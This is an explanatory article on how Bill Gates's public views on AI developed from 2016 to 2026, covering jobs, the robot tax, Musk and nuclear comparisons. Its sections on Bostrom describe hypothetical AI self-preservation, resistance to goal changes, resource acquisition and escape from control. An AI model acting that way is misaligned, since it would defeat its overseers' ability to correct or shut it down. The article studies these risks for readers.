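# Bill Gates on AI from 2016 to 2022

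## What had Gates said about superintelligent AI before 2016?

Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft in 1975, ran it until 2000, and has talked publicly about artificial intelligence for much of the time since. In January 2015 he said he was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Between 2016 and November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, he discussed AI many times, and his tone varied. He disagreed with the entrepreneur Elon Musk about how pressing the danger was, compared AI with nuclear technology, and gave one of OpenAI's models a biology exam. He had described his 2015 worry in several ways, which matter for judging whether it lasted through those years.

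Gates spoke as a philanthropist who was still involved in the software business. According to Microsoft (2020), he gave up his day-to-day role there on 27 June 2008 to spend more time on the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. He remained chairman of the board until February 2014 and a director until March 2020, and he advised Satya Nadella, the chief executive, on technology. So he had access to Microsoft's researchers and a stake in what they built, but he was not an AI researcher, and his main work was in global health.

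### Bostrom's argument

In 2015, Gates recommended *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The book's case for concern has two parts, one about speed and one about goals.

Bostrom expects superintelligence to follow soon after machines reach roughly human level. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the reasoning in 1965. Designing intelligent machines is intellectual work, so a machine as good at it as its designers could improve its own design. The improved machine would be better at making the next improvement, and successive improvements would come faster. But each improvement may be harder to find than the one before, which would slow the process down.

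The half about goals appears in an earlier paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). Bostrom took intelligence to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and argued that more or less any level of it could go with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. A very intelligent machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever. Bostrom thought goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values.

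Bostrom answered the objection that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also see that counting sand is pointless or that harming people is wrong. He argued that even if there are moral truths, and anyone who fully grasps them feels bound by them, a machine could be superb at planning yet lack the faculty for grasping them, and its planning is what would give it power over the world. The thesis covers only which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, not which ones engineers will produce.

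Bostrom added a second thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so machines with very different goals would tend to share them. A machine with a goal for next year can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists then, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it doesn't value its own survival. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because a machine with a different goal would no longer pursue the present one. Bostrom allowed for exceptions, such as a machine that might rewrite its own goals to become a partner others could trust. Resources are also useful for almost any goal, so a machine has a reason to acquire them. In an example from the 2014 book, a machine whose sole aim was to settle a mathematical conjecture might convert the whole Earth into computing hardware for its calculations.

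The two halves together lead to the control problem, which is how to make sure that an AI more capable than people does what they want and stays under their control. The problem is harder the faster machines pass through roughly human level. If that took decades, people could learn from small failures, but if it took a few weeks, they would need a solution beforehand.

### From commercial prize to distant problem, 2004 to 2013

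Gates said little about superintelligent AI in his early remarks on AI. The New York Times (2004) reported that a student asked him whether another technology company could ever be as successful as Microsoft. Gates answered that a breakthrough allowing machines to learn would be worth ten Microsofts.

By 2010 Gates knew of the worry and did not share it. In a review of Matt Ridley's *The Rational Optimist*, he remarked that some people would put super-intelligent computers on a list of future problems. His own list included large-scale bioterrorism and pandemics, "the only threats I can foresee that could kill over a billion people". *Superintelligent AI mentioned as a possible risk by Bill Gates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the review. Readers of the forum guessed at where he had picked up the idea, and several suspected Bostrom or the computer scientist Bill Joy.

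In May 2013, Jessica Lee, an audience member on the Australian television programme *An Audience With Bill Gates*, asked Gates whether AI would ever surpass the human mind and, if so, how humanity would handle it. Her question is on the broadcaster's page for the programme, and Emerj's *All Bill Gates' Artificial Intelligence Quotes* has his reply. Gates said it would be humbling and hard on people when computers took over certain tasks, but machines would need a very long time to match human judgement across many fields. He called it "a solvable problem" and said climate change and other troubles would come first. Asked whether such machines were possible at all, he said yes, after "at least five times as long as Ray Kurzweil says".

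Kurzweil is an inventor who had forecast human-level machine intelligence for 2029. Five times the sixteen years then remaining would put it in the 2090s, though Gates was probably joking. "Solvable" could refer to building such a machine or to living with one, and the mention of climate change alongside it suggests the latter. Either way, Gates in 2013 saw no need to act soon.

### The two statements of January 2015

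Gates sounded different twenty months later, when the journalist Steven Levy asked him whether AI threatened society or even human survival. In Levy (2015), *Bill Gates on Mobile Banking, Connecting the World and AI*, published on 21 January, Gates called the issue "definitely important to worry about" and described two threats. The first was that machines would replace workers faster than new jobs appeared. He did not expect this to be dramatic within ten years, but thought it could be in twenty or thirty. The second was further off and concerned strong AI, meaning AI that can learn and do any intellectual task a human can. Such a system might control resources and have goals that conflicted with human ones, which is close to a short version of Bostrom's argument.

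Gates told Levy that both threats deserved study and that neither was a reason to stop or slow down. He then placed himself nearer to "the Elon Musk, Bill Joy camp" than to Google's. A LessWrong reader found this odd, because Joy's best-known essay, from 2000, had argued for halting research in robotics, genetics and nanotechnology. Gates seems to have agreed with Joy about the danger but not about halting research.

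A week later, on 28 January, Gates made the statement that drew headlines, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. A user called beastcoin asked how great an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet traffic could protect people from it. Gates did not address encryption. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," he wrote, as quoted in Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. He expected that machines would at first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be a good thing "if we manage it well". A few decades after that, he thought, they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He said he agreed with Musk and some others on this and did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

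Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) carried the same words with slightly different punctuation. Business Insider's *Bill Gates thinks super machines could eventually become smarter than humans* misquoted him as being in the camp that is "super concerned about artificial intelligence", so that "super" described the concern rather than the machine. This changes the meaning considerably, because Gates was hopeful about the AI of the near future and concerned about what would come after it.

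In another answer in the session, Gates said he expected computers to be very good at vision, speech and translation within ten years, and he thought robots would master jobs such as picking fruit or moving a hospital patient (Design News, 2015). If the period of useful machines begins around 2025 and concern about superintelligence follows a few decades later, that concern would arise around the middle of the century. Counting instead from the twenty or thirty years he had given Levy for serious trouble with jobs would put it later still.

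People who worked on AI were mostly unpersuaded, including one at his own company. Eric Horvitz, who led research at Microsoft, had said that same week that he did not expect people to lose control of intelligent machines. "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen," The Robot Report quoted him as saying, because he thought developers would be careful about how they used AI systems. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* was more critical, arguing that nothing indicated superintelligence was a tangible threat or even a serious aim of research. That was a fair description of the field in 2015, but it did not quite address Gates's point, since he had not claimed that the threat was near. He and these critics disagreed about whether a danger several decades off, with no working example to study, deserved attention yet.

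### March 2015: the argument from slow brains

In March, Gates told the journalist Ina Fried more about how he ranked the two threats. Business Insider reported that he thought both were solvable, but in the passage it quoted, he used that word only about lost jobs. He said that machines that do people's work produce "an embarrassment of riches", and that the difficulty is the pace of the change. He offered no similar reassurance about intelligence greater than human, and said he was keen to talk to anyone who believed they had a way to prevent it. This was clearly less confident than his easy "solvable" of 2013. He mentioned that Musk had just given money for research on the question, and that Horvitz had given some to Stanford. Horvitz was funding this research even though he did not expect the danger to come about.

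Gates made his fullest argument on 29 March 2015 at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in Hainan, China. *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA* (Liu, 2015) describes a breakfast meeting on innovation with Gates, Musk and Robin Li, head of the Chinese search company Baidu. Musk compared AI with nuclear research, where releasing energy is easy and containing it is hard, and he wanted vastly more effort to go into making AI safe than into advancing it. Gates said he agreed with Musk about how serious the risk was, according to CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015), and he told the audience to read Bostrom.

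He then gave his own reason, which 33rd Square's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More* (2015) transcribed from a video with poor sound. Evolution, he said, has given people a general-purpose learning algorithm that turns experience into knowledge, but it runs on bad hardware. The brain is slow, has little memory and can pass on data only by talking, and every new human being starts from nothing, unable even to walk. No one had yet reproduced the algorithm in software. Once somebody did, the machine running it would have none of these limits, so it would be superhuman "almost as soon as that algorithm is implanted in silicon". People might not even notice when it matched them. It could also read the text people had put on the internet. By putting it there, Gates said, "We've essentially been building the content base for the superintelligence."

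Gates reaches Bostrom's conclusion about speed with a simpler argument. It requires only a human-like learner on better hardware, rather than Good's machine that repeatedly redesigns itself. But it makes two assumptions of its own. The first is that human learning is one algorithm that somebody will find whole, when engineers might instead assemble it piece by piece over many years, with machines ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others. The second is that silicon would run the algorithm faster than the brain does from the start, though an early version might well be slow and expensive. The argument gives a reason to expect that the machine would be powerful but doesn't address its goals, so Gates still needed Bostrom's argument about goals to support the fear that it might work against people.

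Gates himself showed no doubt that morning, asking of those who dismissed the problem, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" The physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, was pleased to share the question. *Gates & Musk discuss AI* (Tegmark, 2015) also notes that Gates had called the institute's new research programme on beneficial AI "absolutely fantastic". Musk had asked for safety to come well ahead of progress, but Gates wanted both at once, and at the same breakfast he welcomed China's growing support for basic research, including computer science. The South China Morning Post explained that he was commenting on Li's proposal for a "China Brain", a state-backed effort to make the country a world leader in AI.

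### Three claims

In 2015 Gates made three separate claims: that superintelligence is a real danger, that it is decades away, and that people should work on the problem now. His later remarks are easy to misread because a person can hold one of these claims without the others. For example, he said in 2017 that he and Musk disagreed about the control problem. Futurism's *Everyone Has an Opinion* quotes him denying that people should feel it was "imminent", but he had never said it was.

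The claim that the danger is real was the newest of the three for Gates, who had left superintelligence off his own list in 2010. In 2015 he had no incident or experiment to support it. The claim rested on reasoning about what a superintelligent machine could do and what goals it might have, so he could keep it or give it up without any change in the evidence.

The timing differs from the other two because events can contradict it. It is also the vaguest of the three, since Gates put it at a few decades but never fixed the starting point. The remark at Boao about silicon does not shorten that estimate, because it concerned how quickly a machine would pass from human level to far above it, and a sudden transition could still be forty years away.

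Gates's call to start work now needs more support than the claims that the danger is real and distant, since many such dangers can wait. At Boao he argued that machines would pass human level before anyone noticed. If he was right, the work could not wait, because there would be no time to begin afterwards. By work he meant research, not slowing AI itself, and it is hard to tell how much research he wanted. In these interviews he praised what Musk and Horvitz had given but announced no gift of his own. One LessWrong reader, discussing the Levy interview, had already pointed out that Gates could be sincere about AI and still do nothing, if it ranked eleventh on his list of threats and the first ten kept him busy.

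## Did he still worry about losing control of AI between 2016 and 2018?

After 2015, Gates still described loss of control as a real problem, but he emphasized it less and talked more about jobs. He also began to disagree publicly with Musk, and many people took this to mean he had changed his mind.

### Davos, Reddit and the Code Conference, 2016

On 22 January 2016, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Gates responded to the physicist Stephen Hawking's warnings that AI might end humanity. Emerj paraphrases him as saying he was concerned that an AI might not share human goals, and that the danger was worth watching but not yet pressing. The concern about goals comes from Bostrom. Gates was much calmer about the urgency than he had been at Boao ten months earlier, when he asked how anyone could fail to see the challenge. He also spoke cheerfully about drones that day, saying they could help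 farmers and rescue teams.

Gates still sided with Musk. In March 2016 he held another question-and-answer session on Reddit, where users asked him about regulating AI, among other things. In *Bill Gates on Reddit*, Hutt (2016) put Gates's agreement with Musk and Hawking in the headline.

On 1 June Bill and Melinda Gates appeared at the Code Conference, an annual gathering of technology executives in California, mainly to discuss philanthropy, but Gates digressed into AI. He called it "the holy grail" and the big dream of anyone who had ever worked in computer science, according to Quartz's *Bill Gates says these are the two books we should all read*. He recommended Bostrom's book and *The Master Algorithm* (2015), in which the computer scientist Pedro Domingos argues that a single learning program could in principle derive all knowledge from data. Gates had assumed something similar about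 human learning in his argument at Boao. Domingos did not share Bostrom's alarm, so the two books together presented both sides of the argument.

Gates said at the conference that AI would take existing jobs and leave a surplus of labour, and that people would have to make sure they stayed in control of superintelligent machines. He had described both threats to Levy in 2015. *Bill Gates: AI Is The 'Holy Grail'*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot, adds that he planned to talk to others about how to keep control and that he mentioned work at Stanford, possibly the research Horvitz had funded there. The machines he worried about controlling were the same ones he was enthusiastic about, since the dream he praised was of machines "more capable than human intelligence".

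He also made a forecast that people could check: within ten years, robots would be driving and doing warehouse work.

### The robot tax, 2017

Gates proposed a policy for only one of his two problems. In February 2017 he told Kevin Delaney, the editor of Quartz, that governments should tax robots that replace workers. The World Economic Forum republished the transcript as *Bill Gates: This is why we should tax robots*. His example was a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work a year. The government collects income tax and social security tax on that worker's pay. If a robot takes over the job, the government loses that revenue, so Gates thought it should tax the robot "at a similar level".

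In the United States, social security and Medicare taxes come to 15.3% of an ordinary wage, of which the employer pays half. On $50,000 that is $7,650 a year, before any income tax. A factory that replaced a hundred such workers would cost the government at least $765,000 a year in lost taxes. Gates wanted to recover money like this and spend it on work that needs human empathy, such as caring for the elderly, teaching smaller classes and helping children with special needs. He thought governments had to take charge because businesses would not use the freed labour to help people on low incomes.

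He also wanted the tax to slow automation. He argued that machines would become good enough and cheap enough to take over a whole type of job at roughly the same time. The places that lost the most jobs would need time to adjust, and a slower pace would also let officials find out which retraining programmes worked. He preferred a tax to a ban, and he worried that people might fear innovation more than they welcomed it.

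A robot earns no wage, so a robot tax would have to be based on something else, perhaps the machine's price or the pay of the workers it displaced. Gates did not say which he would tax. He noticed a related difficulty when he mentioned restaurants where customers order for themselves and asked, "what do you call that?"

Economists objected mainly to the idea of discouraging robots, as Pringle (2026) recounts in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, said in 2017 that Gates was "seriously astray" and that the tax risked being "protectionism against progress". Robert Seamans of New York University agreed that automation called for new thinking about taxation, but argued that a robot tax would deter investment and so lower growth. He thought it could also hurt the workers it was supposed to protect. If a robot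 does one part of a job and makes the people doing the rest more productive, a firm with fewer robots may hire fewer people and raise their pay more slowly. The size of this effect depends on how often robots help workers rather than replace them, and Seamans said he was judging by the data then available.

The proposal marks a change in Gates's thinking about AI. In 2015 he had told Levy that neither threat was a reason to slow down. Two years later he was willing to slow automation to protect jobs, but he suggested nothing comparable for the control problem.

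### The disagreement with Musk, September 2017

In a joint interview with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, published in WSJ. Magazine in September 2017, Gates said that the control problem "isn't something that people should feel is imminent" and that people should not panic about it, but that they should not "blithely ignore the fact that eventually that problem could emerge" (VentureBeat, 2017). He also said that he and Musk disagreed. Musk had told a meeting of US governors that year that unregulated AI was dangerous, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had criticised him for it, as Futurism reported.

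Many editors used only the first half of Gates's statement in their headlines. VentureBeat's headline was that Gates and Nadella disagreed with Musk about an imminent threat, and Futurism's was the advice not to panic. In its article, VentureBeat also wrote that the two men thought the threat "won't happen anytime soon, if at all". The phrase "if at all" is wrong about Gates, who had just said that the problem could emerge.

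Gates's full statement in 2017 departed less from his 2015 views than the headlines suggested. In 2015 he had called superintelligence a real danger and said he was in the camp that is concerned. In 2017 he still accepted that the control problem "could" arise, though that is a weaker claim. He had earlier placed the danger a few decades away, which is consistent with calling it "not imminent" in 2017. However, he now asked for much less. At Boao in 2015 he had told his audience to read Bostrom and praised a new research programme on the subject. In 2017 he asked people not to ignore the problem, which did not require them to fund or research anything.

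Gates's attitude to Musk changed most visibly. He had named Musk as an ally three times in 2015. But Musk's position had also changed. At Boao, Musk had asked for far more effort on safety, and by 2017 he was urging politicians to worry about unregulated AI. Someone who believed throughout, as Gates did in 2015, that the danger was real but decades away could have agreed with Musk in 2015 and found him alarmist two years later.

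Nadella's presence may also have affected Gates's tone in the 2017 interview, but it probably doesn't explain his position. Microsoft was selling AI and Gates was still one of its directors, so it was awkward to dwell on AI as a threat to humanity while sitting beside the chief executive. However, VentureBeat's reporter found Gates rather confrontational and Nadella calm, which doesn't suggest that Gates was holding back to please Nadella. More importantly, Gates had already said at Davos, twenty months before, that the danger was real but not pressing.

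Gates still thought superintelligence could be dangerous, but he probably became less insistent about it between the spring of 2015 and the start of 2016. His quarrel with Musk probably made this change noticeable later.

### "Simply better software", January 2018

According to Emerj, Gates likened AI to "simply better software" at Davos on 25 January 2018. He was enthusiastic about factories using cameras and machine learning to monitor valuable or risky operations. He told Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business in an interview that people could look forward to longer vacations. If the world could make twice as much with less labour, he said, "the purpose of humanity is not just to sit behind a counter".

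The interview produced two nearly opposite headlines. Fox Business, which broadcast it, ran *Bill Gates isn’t convinced that AI will replace humans*, while Slashdot shared a Business Insider story under the headline *Bill Gates Thinks AI Taking Everyone's Jobs Could be a Good Thing*. Gates expected machines to take over a lot of work and thought people would gain from it. He sounded much more relaxed about this than he had eleven months earlier, when he wanted a tax to slow it down.

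Gates moved furthest from his 2015 position when he compared AI with software. He had told Levy that he feared conflicting goals in strong AI, but ordinary software has no goals that could conflict with its owner's. He may have meant only the AI of 2018, which was mostly programs for narrow tasks. That would fit his 2015 forecast that machines would be useful for a long time before any became dangerous. He later rejected this way of thinking about AI. *My open letter to Congress about AI*, which he addressed to the members of the incoming 120th Congress, calls the analogy with personal computers and the internet "totally misleading".

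### The ten-year forecast in 2026

Gates had predicted that robots would drive and do warehouse work within ten years, a period that ended in June 2026. He already seemed less sure of the date in the Quartz interview, where he said machines would affect driving, warehouse work and room cleaning "certainly in the next 20 years". Either he had doubled his estimate in eight months, or ten years was his best guess and twenty was the longest he thought it could take.

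Robots were doing both kinds of work by 2026. Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, was carrying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities, and Amazon announced in 2025 that it had put its millionth robot to work. But people still drove the great majority of taxis and lorries, and Amazon still employed a huge warehouse workforce. Gates was right if he meant only that robots would be able to do these jobs in some places, since they had not replaced most of the people doing them.

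In *Guest essay*, an abridged version of a long essay on AI that he published in August 2026, Gates wrote that robots lagged behind AI but would eventually become far cheaper too. He expected robots to start competing with people for some physical tasks, such as those in construction and hospitality, by the end of the decade. He also made an exception for robots in an interview for Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), saying, "other than robots, I'd say the bad stuff is imminent."

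Gates had also expected jobs to be affected in a different order. His examples in 2016 and 2017 were mostly of manual work, including a machine that made hamburgers. In 2026 he thought that sales, customer support, software engineering and paralegal work might be among the first jobs affected. He wrote that employment had already fallen significantly among young workers in the occupations most open to automation, but not among their older colleagues. He still expected change to come suddenly, and *Guest essay* partly explains this by saying that researchers were quickly making models more reliable. *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026), a translation of longer extracts, adds that once an AI does a job with almost no errors, nobody needs to supervise it, and companies have every financial reason to let it work alone.

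### The tax again, and "Human Reserved" work

Gates published the full essay on his website on 26 August 2026 as *The choices we make about AI now are critical*. He argued that the world had no plan for AI and needed one. He called for new national bodies to coordinate policy, an international organisation drawing on nuclear inspections and aviation rules, a tax on AI and robots, and jobs reserved for people.

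The new tax would cover AI tokens as well as robots. Tokens are the small units AI companies use to measure how much work their models do, so taxing them would make it more expensive to replace an office worker with AI, which a tax on robots alone would not do. Gates argued that the present system favours machines because an employer pays payroll tax on a worker's earnings but can usually deduct the cost of a robot immediately. Employers can deduct wages too, so the bias comes from the payroll tax and from deducting a machine's whole cost at once, even if it will last for years. He wanted the tax to exempt uses that only do good, such as making medicine and education cheaper.

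People had widely dismissed the tax in 2017. Gates now granted that it was inefficient but said his critics had overlooked what work is worth to individuals and to society. With innovation speeding up, he wrote, "we'll be able to afford a little inefficiency". That is a reasonable reply to Summers, since a country that is growing quickly can give up some growth to keep people employed. But it does not address Seamans's concern that the tax could reduce employment wherever robots make workers more productive.

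Gates had also lost confidence that some jobs would be safe without protection. In 2017 he had counted on human empathy to keep people employed in care and teaching. By 2026 he expected machines to be able to do much of this work too, and he wanted society to choose to keep some of it for people. He called such work "Human Reserved". According to GeekWire, which interviewed him about the essay, he was thinking of nature reserves, where people could build but decide not to. The idea came partly from watching the carers who looked after his father, who had Alzheimer's disease. He had been discussing with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how to raise the reserved share of work to 40%, with shorter working days and earlier retirement to spread the work among more people. In 2018 he had presented extra free time simply as a benefit of automation.

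### "Many years from now"

Gates told GeekWire that he had previously thought loss of control was something to worry about "many years from now", but that he was no longer convinced. His recollection matches what he said at the time. He put the danger a few decades away in 2015, said it was not pressing in 2016 and denied that it was imminent in 2017.

One reason he gave for the change was that AI had improved far faster than he expected, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), which carried his interview with The New York Times. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had shocked him because such systems were now "in a meaningful sense better than I am" at programming, the subject he knows best. He also thought companies were ignoring developments they had once said would call for more caution, including AI escaping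 its makers' control.

Speaking to GeekWire, Gates mentioned Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. Greenblatt had said on a podcast two weeks earlier that developers understand less of what happens inside their systems as the systems become more capable, and that sufficiently advanced ones could end up working against them. Gates was struck that experts were saying this. "I mean, what kind of risk have we chosen to run here?" he asked.

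The essay warned that more powerful models "could begin to act against our interests and we could lose control". Slashdot's *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development* quotes the passage from a CNN report, along with Gates's remark that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide. He didn't expect anyone to produce one, because the geopolitical and economic incentives were too strong. He had still given up the view he expressed to Levy in 2015, that the risk from strong AI was no reason to slow down.

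Gates still did not treat loss of control as the most immediate danger. His most specific demand was for compulsory monitoring of any AI model that can design new molecules, because someone could use it to engineer a disease. A month after the essay, Chen (2026) reported in *Bill Gates says it's 'completely irresponsible' for AI to not have safeguards* that Gates considered bad actors with AI tools the more present danger.

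## Why did he compare AI with nuclear technology in 2019, and what did he write on his blog?

Gates compared AI with nuclear technology while answering a question about ethics, in a talk mostly about health and schools. He was speaking on 18 March 2019 at the launch of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, a day of talks and panels. The institute wanted AI to help people do more rather than rival human intelligence, according to The Gradient's *Stanford's Human-Centered AI Launch Symposium*. Superintelligence was therefore an unlikely subject, although the speakers included Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was trying to build strong AI.

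Two graduates of AI4ALL, a programme for groups underrepresented in AI research that Melinda Gates had helped to fund, interviewed Gates on stage. Amy Jin, a first-year student at Harvard, had used AI to judge surgeons' skill from their hand movements. Stephanie Tena-Meza, a high school student, had worked on measuring water quality in the Colorado River. Stanford HAI's *Bill Gates joins graduates of Stanford AI4ALL in a fireside chat* (2019) records that they asked him about the ethical challenges of AI. He replied, "The world hasn't had that many technologies that are both promising and dangerous."

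The Stanford Daily's *Bill Gates, Gov. Gavin Newsom speak at unveiling* (2019) quotes the rest of the remark: "We had nuclear weapons and nuclear energy, and so far so good." Stanford HAI and CNET's *Bill Gates says AI should improve education and medicine* (2019) both reported the comparison without "so far so good," which made Gates sound more worried than he was.

He also noted that governments had developed nuclear reactors and bombs almost entirely by themselves, whereas universities and private companies were leading in AI. As a result, he said, "the government just doesn't see it in the same way".

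### The rest of the talk

Gates said of the areas where AI had already helped society, "I won't say there are that many," according to the CNET report reproduced in full in MacSurfer's *Bill Gates says AI should improve education and medicine*. One of his examples was still a forecast. Researchers had searched the genetic data of 23andMe, a DNA-testing company, and found that a shortage of the element selenium might contribute to premature births in Africa. A programme would give extra selenium to 20,000 women, with results due in 18 months. Gates expected about 15% fewer premature births, which he thought would save some 80,000 lives a year across Africa.

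He hoped for even more from AI in education, because people knew so little about what works there. He said that the best teacher ever might have lived a hundred years ago, which nobody could say of doctors, and that computers in classrooms had been worth practically nothing. He wanted researchers to use machine learning to find out what good teachers do and what keeps pupils interested, but this would require following pupils for years without violating their privacy.

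The one technical worry Gates raised was that deep learning systems, which were behind most recent progress in AI, were "mostly opaque". He found this "troubling" and hoped somebody would make them easier to explain without making them perform worse. Opacity also makes the control problem harder, since people can't easily check the goals of a system they don't understand, but Gates does not seem to have made that connection at Stanford.

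### The antibiotic

Gates's main example of AI saving lives was azithromycin, a common antibiotic. He said that giving it to children in some countries once a year costs two cents and saves a hundred thousand lives. He did not believe anyone could have handled "the dimensionality of this problem to find the solution" without machine learning.

The evidence that azithromycin saves lives comes from MORDOR, a trial that the Gates Foundation paid for and that was reported in *Mass azithromycin distribution for reducing childhood mortality in sub-Saharan Africa* (Keenan, Bailey and colleagues, 2018). The trial randomly assigned 1,533 communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania to receive either azithromycin or a placebo. Health workers offered the assigned treatment to every child aged between one month and five years, twice a year for two years. In the placebo communities, 16.5 children in every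 thousand died each year. The rate was 13.5% lower in the azithromycin communities, or about two fewer deaths per thousand children each year. In Niger, which had by far the highest death rate, the rate was 18.1% lower with azithromycin. The reductions in Malawi and Tanzania were small enough to be due to chance.

Gates's figure of a hundred thousand lives is plausible for a large programme. At the trial's average rate, health workers would have to treat about 45 million children to prevent that many deaths in a year, or about 20 million if death rates everywhere were as high as in Niger.

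He was wrong about machine learning, though, because neither the idea for the trial nor its analysis used it. The idea came from campaigns that had already given out more than 600 million doses of azithromycin to fight trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness. Doctors noticed that the drug also seemed to help against malaria, diarrhoea and pneumonia, and two studies in Ethiopia suggested that fewer children died where people took it. Keenan and colleagues then tested the idea by comparing deaths in the two groups. They used negative binomial regression, a standard statistical method for counts of events, and reshuffled the treatment labels 10,000 times to see whether chance could explain the difference.

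Gates may have been thinking about why the antibiotic works, which is a separate question. The Stanford Daily reports that he mentioned it while discussing gut bacteria, whose effects on health are complicated enough for machine learning to be useful. Keenan and colleagues did not study how the drug prevents deaths. *Effect of biannual azithromycin distribution on antibody responses*, a later study of 30 communities in Niger, found that children on azithromycin caught *Campylobacter*, a gut infection, 29% less often. It found no significant difference for the other infections tested. Machine learning might well help with research of this kind, but Gates credited AI with a finding that came from a randomised trial, and health workers can save lives with the drug without knowing how it works.

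### What the comparison implies

Gates saw promise in nuclear technology. He had founded a reactor company, TerraPower, and three weeks before the talk he had praised advanced reactors in print as a source of safe, carbon-free energy. So he was comparing AI to a technology with very large benefits as well as very large dangers, and few other technologies have both.

At Boao in 2015, Musk compared AI with nuclear research to make a point about losing control. Gates's comparison is mainly about what people choose to do with a technology. A bomb has no goals and destroys a city only if somebody uses it or makes a mistake, so the comparison suits the danger of people misusing AI as a tool much better than it suits the control problem. A reactor can run out of control, as the one at Chernobyl did in 1986, but it doesn't try to stop its operators from shutting it down. Bostrom argues that a very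 capable machine would have a reason to do that.

The phrase "so far so good" is also a bit generous to nuclear technology. The United States destroyed two Japanese cities with it in 1945, and several later crises came close to nuclear war. Any good record since then depends partly on conditions that don't hold for AI. Bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can measure, and most nuclear power stations use fuel that isn't enriched enough for a weapon. A trained AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, and the same model might help to design a medicine or a poison. Governments can restrict the specialised chips needed to train the largest models, but this doesn't let them control what happens to a model once it is public.

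Gates does not mention superintelligence or the control problem in any of the four accounts of the talk. He may have mentioned them briefly and the reporters left it out. But CNET's reporter, who noted that Gates had expressed worries about AI for years, would probably have reported a new warning.

When Gates returned to the comparison later, he was more interested in how countries had controlled nuclear weapons. Pringle (2023), in *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons*, reported that he saw the international system for limiting their spread as a precedent for rules on AI. According to GeekWire, the international AI organisation he proposed in August 2026 was to draw on nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the treaties that protect the ozone layer. The aviation and ozone rules address his 2019 point about who develops the technology, because they apply to things that private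 companies make and sell. He also told GeekWire that he wanted compulsory monitoring of models that can design molecules, including free ones. Unlike the uranium that nuclear inspectors deal with, a model can be copied, and he said the rules should prevent a company from copying one elsewhere and removing the monitoring.

By 2026 Gates distrusted comparisons between AI's effects and those of any past innovation, not only personal computers. In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, he said this was because no earlier technology could think and move like a human. He could still model AI inspections on nuclear ones without contradicting himself, since inspections might work for AI even if its effects are unprecedented.

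### Books, lists and letters, 2017 to 2019

Gates wrote much less about AI in these years than he said in interviews, and what he wrote was mostly cheerful. In September 2017 he contributed the foreword to *Hit Refresh*, Satya Nadella's book about Microsoft, and posted it on GatesNotes, his personal website. He imagined an AI agent that would notice when someone had ten minutes free at work and help with something on their to-do list. NDTV quotes him as writing that AI was "on the verge of making our lives more productive and creative". According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI will drive productivity, creativity*, he added that every new technology brings challenges and asked whether people would trust an agent with all their information, a privacy question that assumes the agent works as intended.

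Gates did not mention the control problem in the foreword, but in his joint interview with Nadella the same month, he said that people should not ignore it. He evidently still worried about control and did not think a foreword to a chief executive's book was the place to say so. His silence on the subject in other cheerful pieces may not show that he had stopped worrying either.

A year later, Gates (2018) reviewed *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* by the historian Yuval Noah Harari for The New York Times, in *What Are the Biggest Problems Facing Us in the 21st Century?* Harari advises people to know which things to worry about, and how much, rather than to stop worrying. The full review, which Gates also posted on the book's Goodreads page, opens with a list of modern worries that includes "the rise of A.I." along with terrorism, climate change and the loss of privacy. Gates then discusses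 terrorism, privacy and several other subjects at more length, but never says how much people should worry about AI. He comes closest at the end, where he asks what would give people a reason to get up in the morning if most of them no longer needed to work. This is the first of the two threats he had described to Levy in 2015, but without the loss of income.

In February 2019, MIT Technology Review asked Gates to choose its ten breakthrough technologies of the year. The editors offered him a shortlist of twenty and he rejected nearly all of it, according to MIT Technology Review's *How Bill Gates thinks about the future* (2019). His own list, given in full in Kurious' *Innovations That Will Leave a Mark on 2019*, had two entries close to AI, robots with more dexterous hands and "smooth-talking AI assistants". The others included new reactors, cancer vaccines, a meatless burger and toilets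 that need no sewer. In the accompanying essay, *How we’ll invent the future*, Gates (2019) wrote about AI only as an assistant that might sort people's email, leaving them half an hour to have coffee with a friend or help a child with homework.

He also tried to imagine such a list in 2039, which he hoped would be almost entirely about well-being, with inventors asking how to make people happier and help them find meaningful connections. The essay mentions neither of the two threats he had described in 2015, although he had expected serious trouble with jobs by about then. He was describing his hopes rather than making a forecast, but he could have said what might get in the way.

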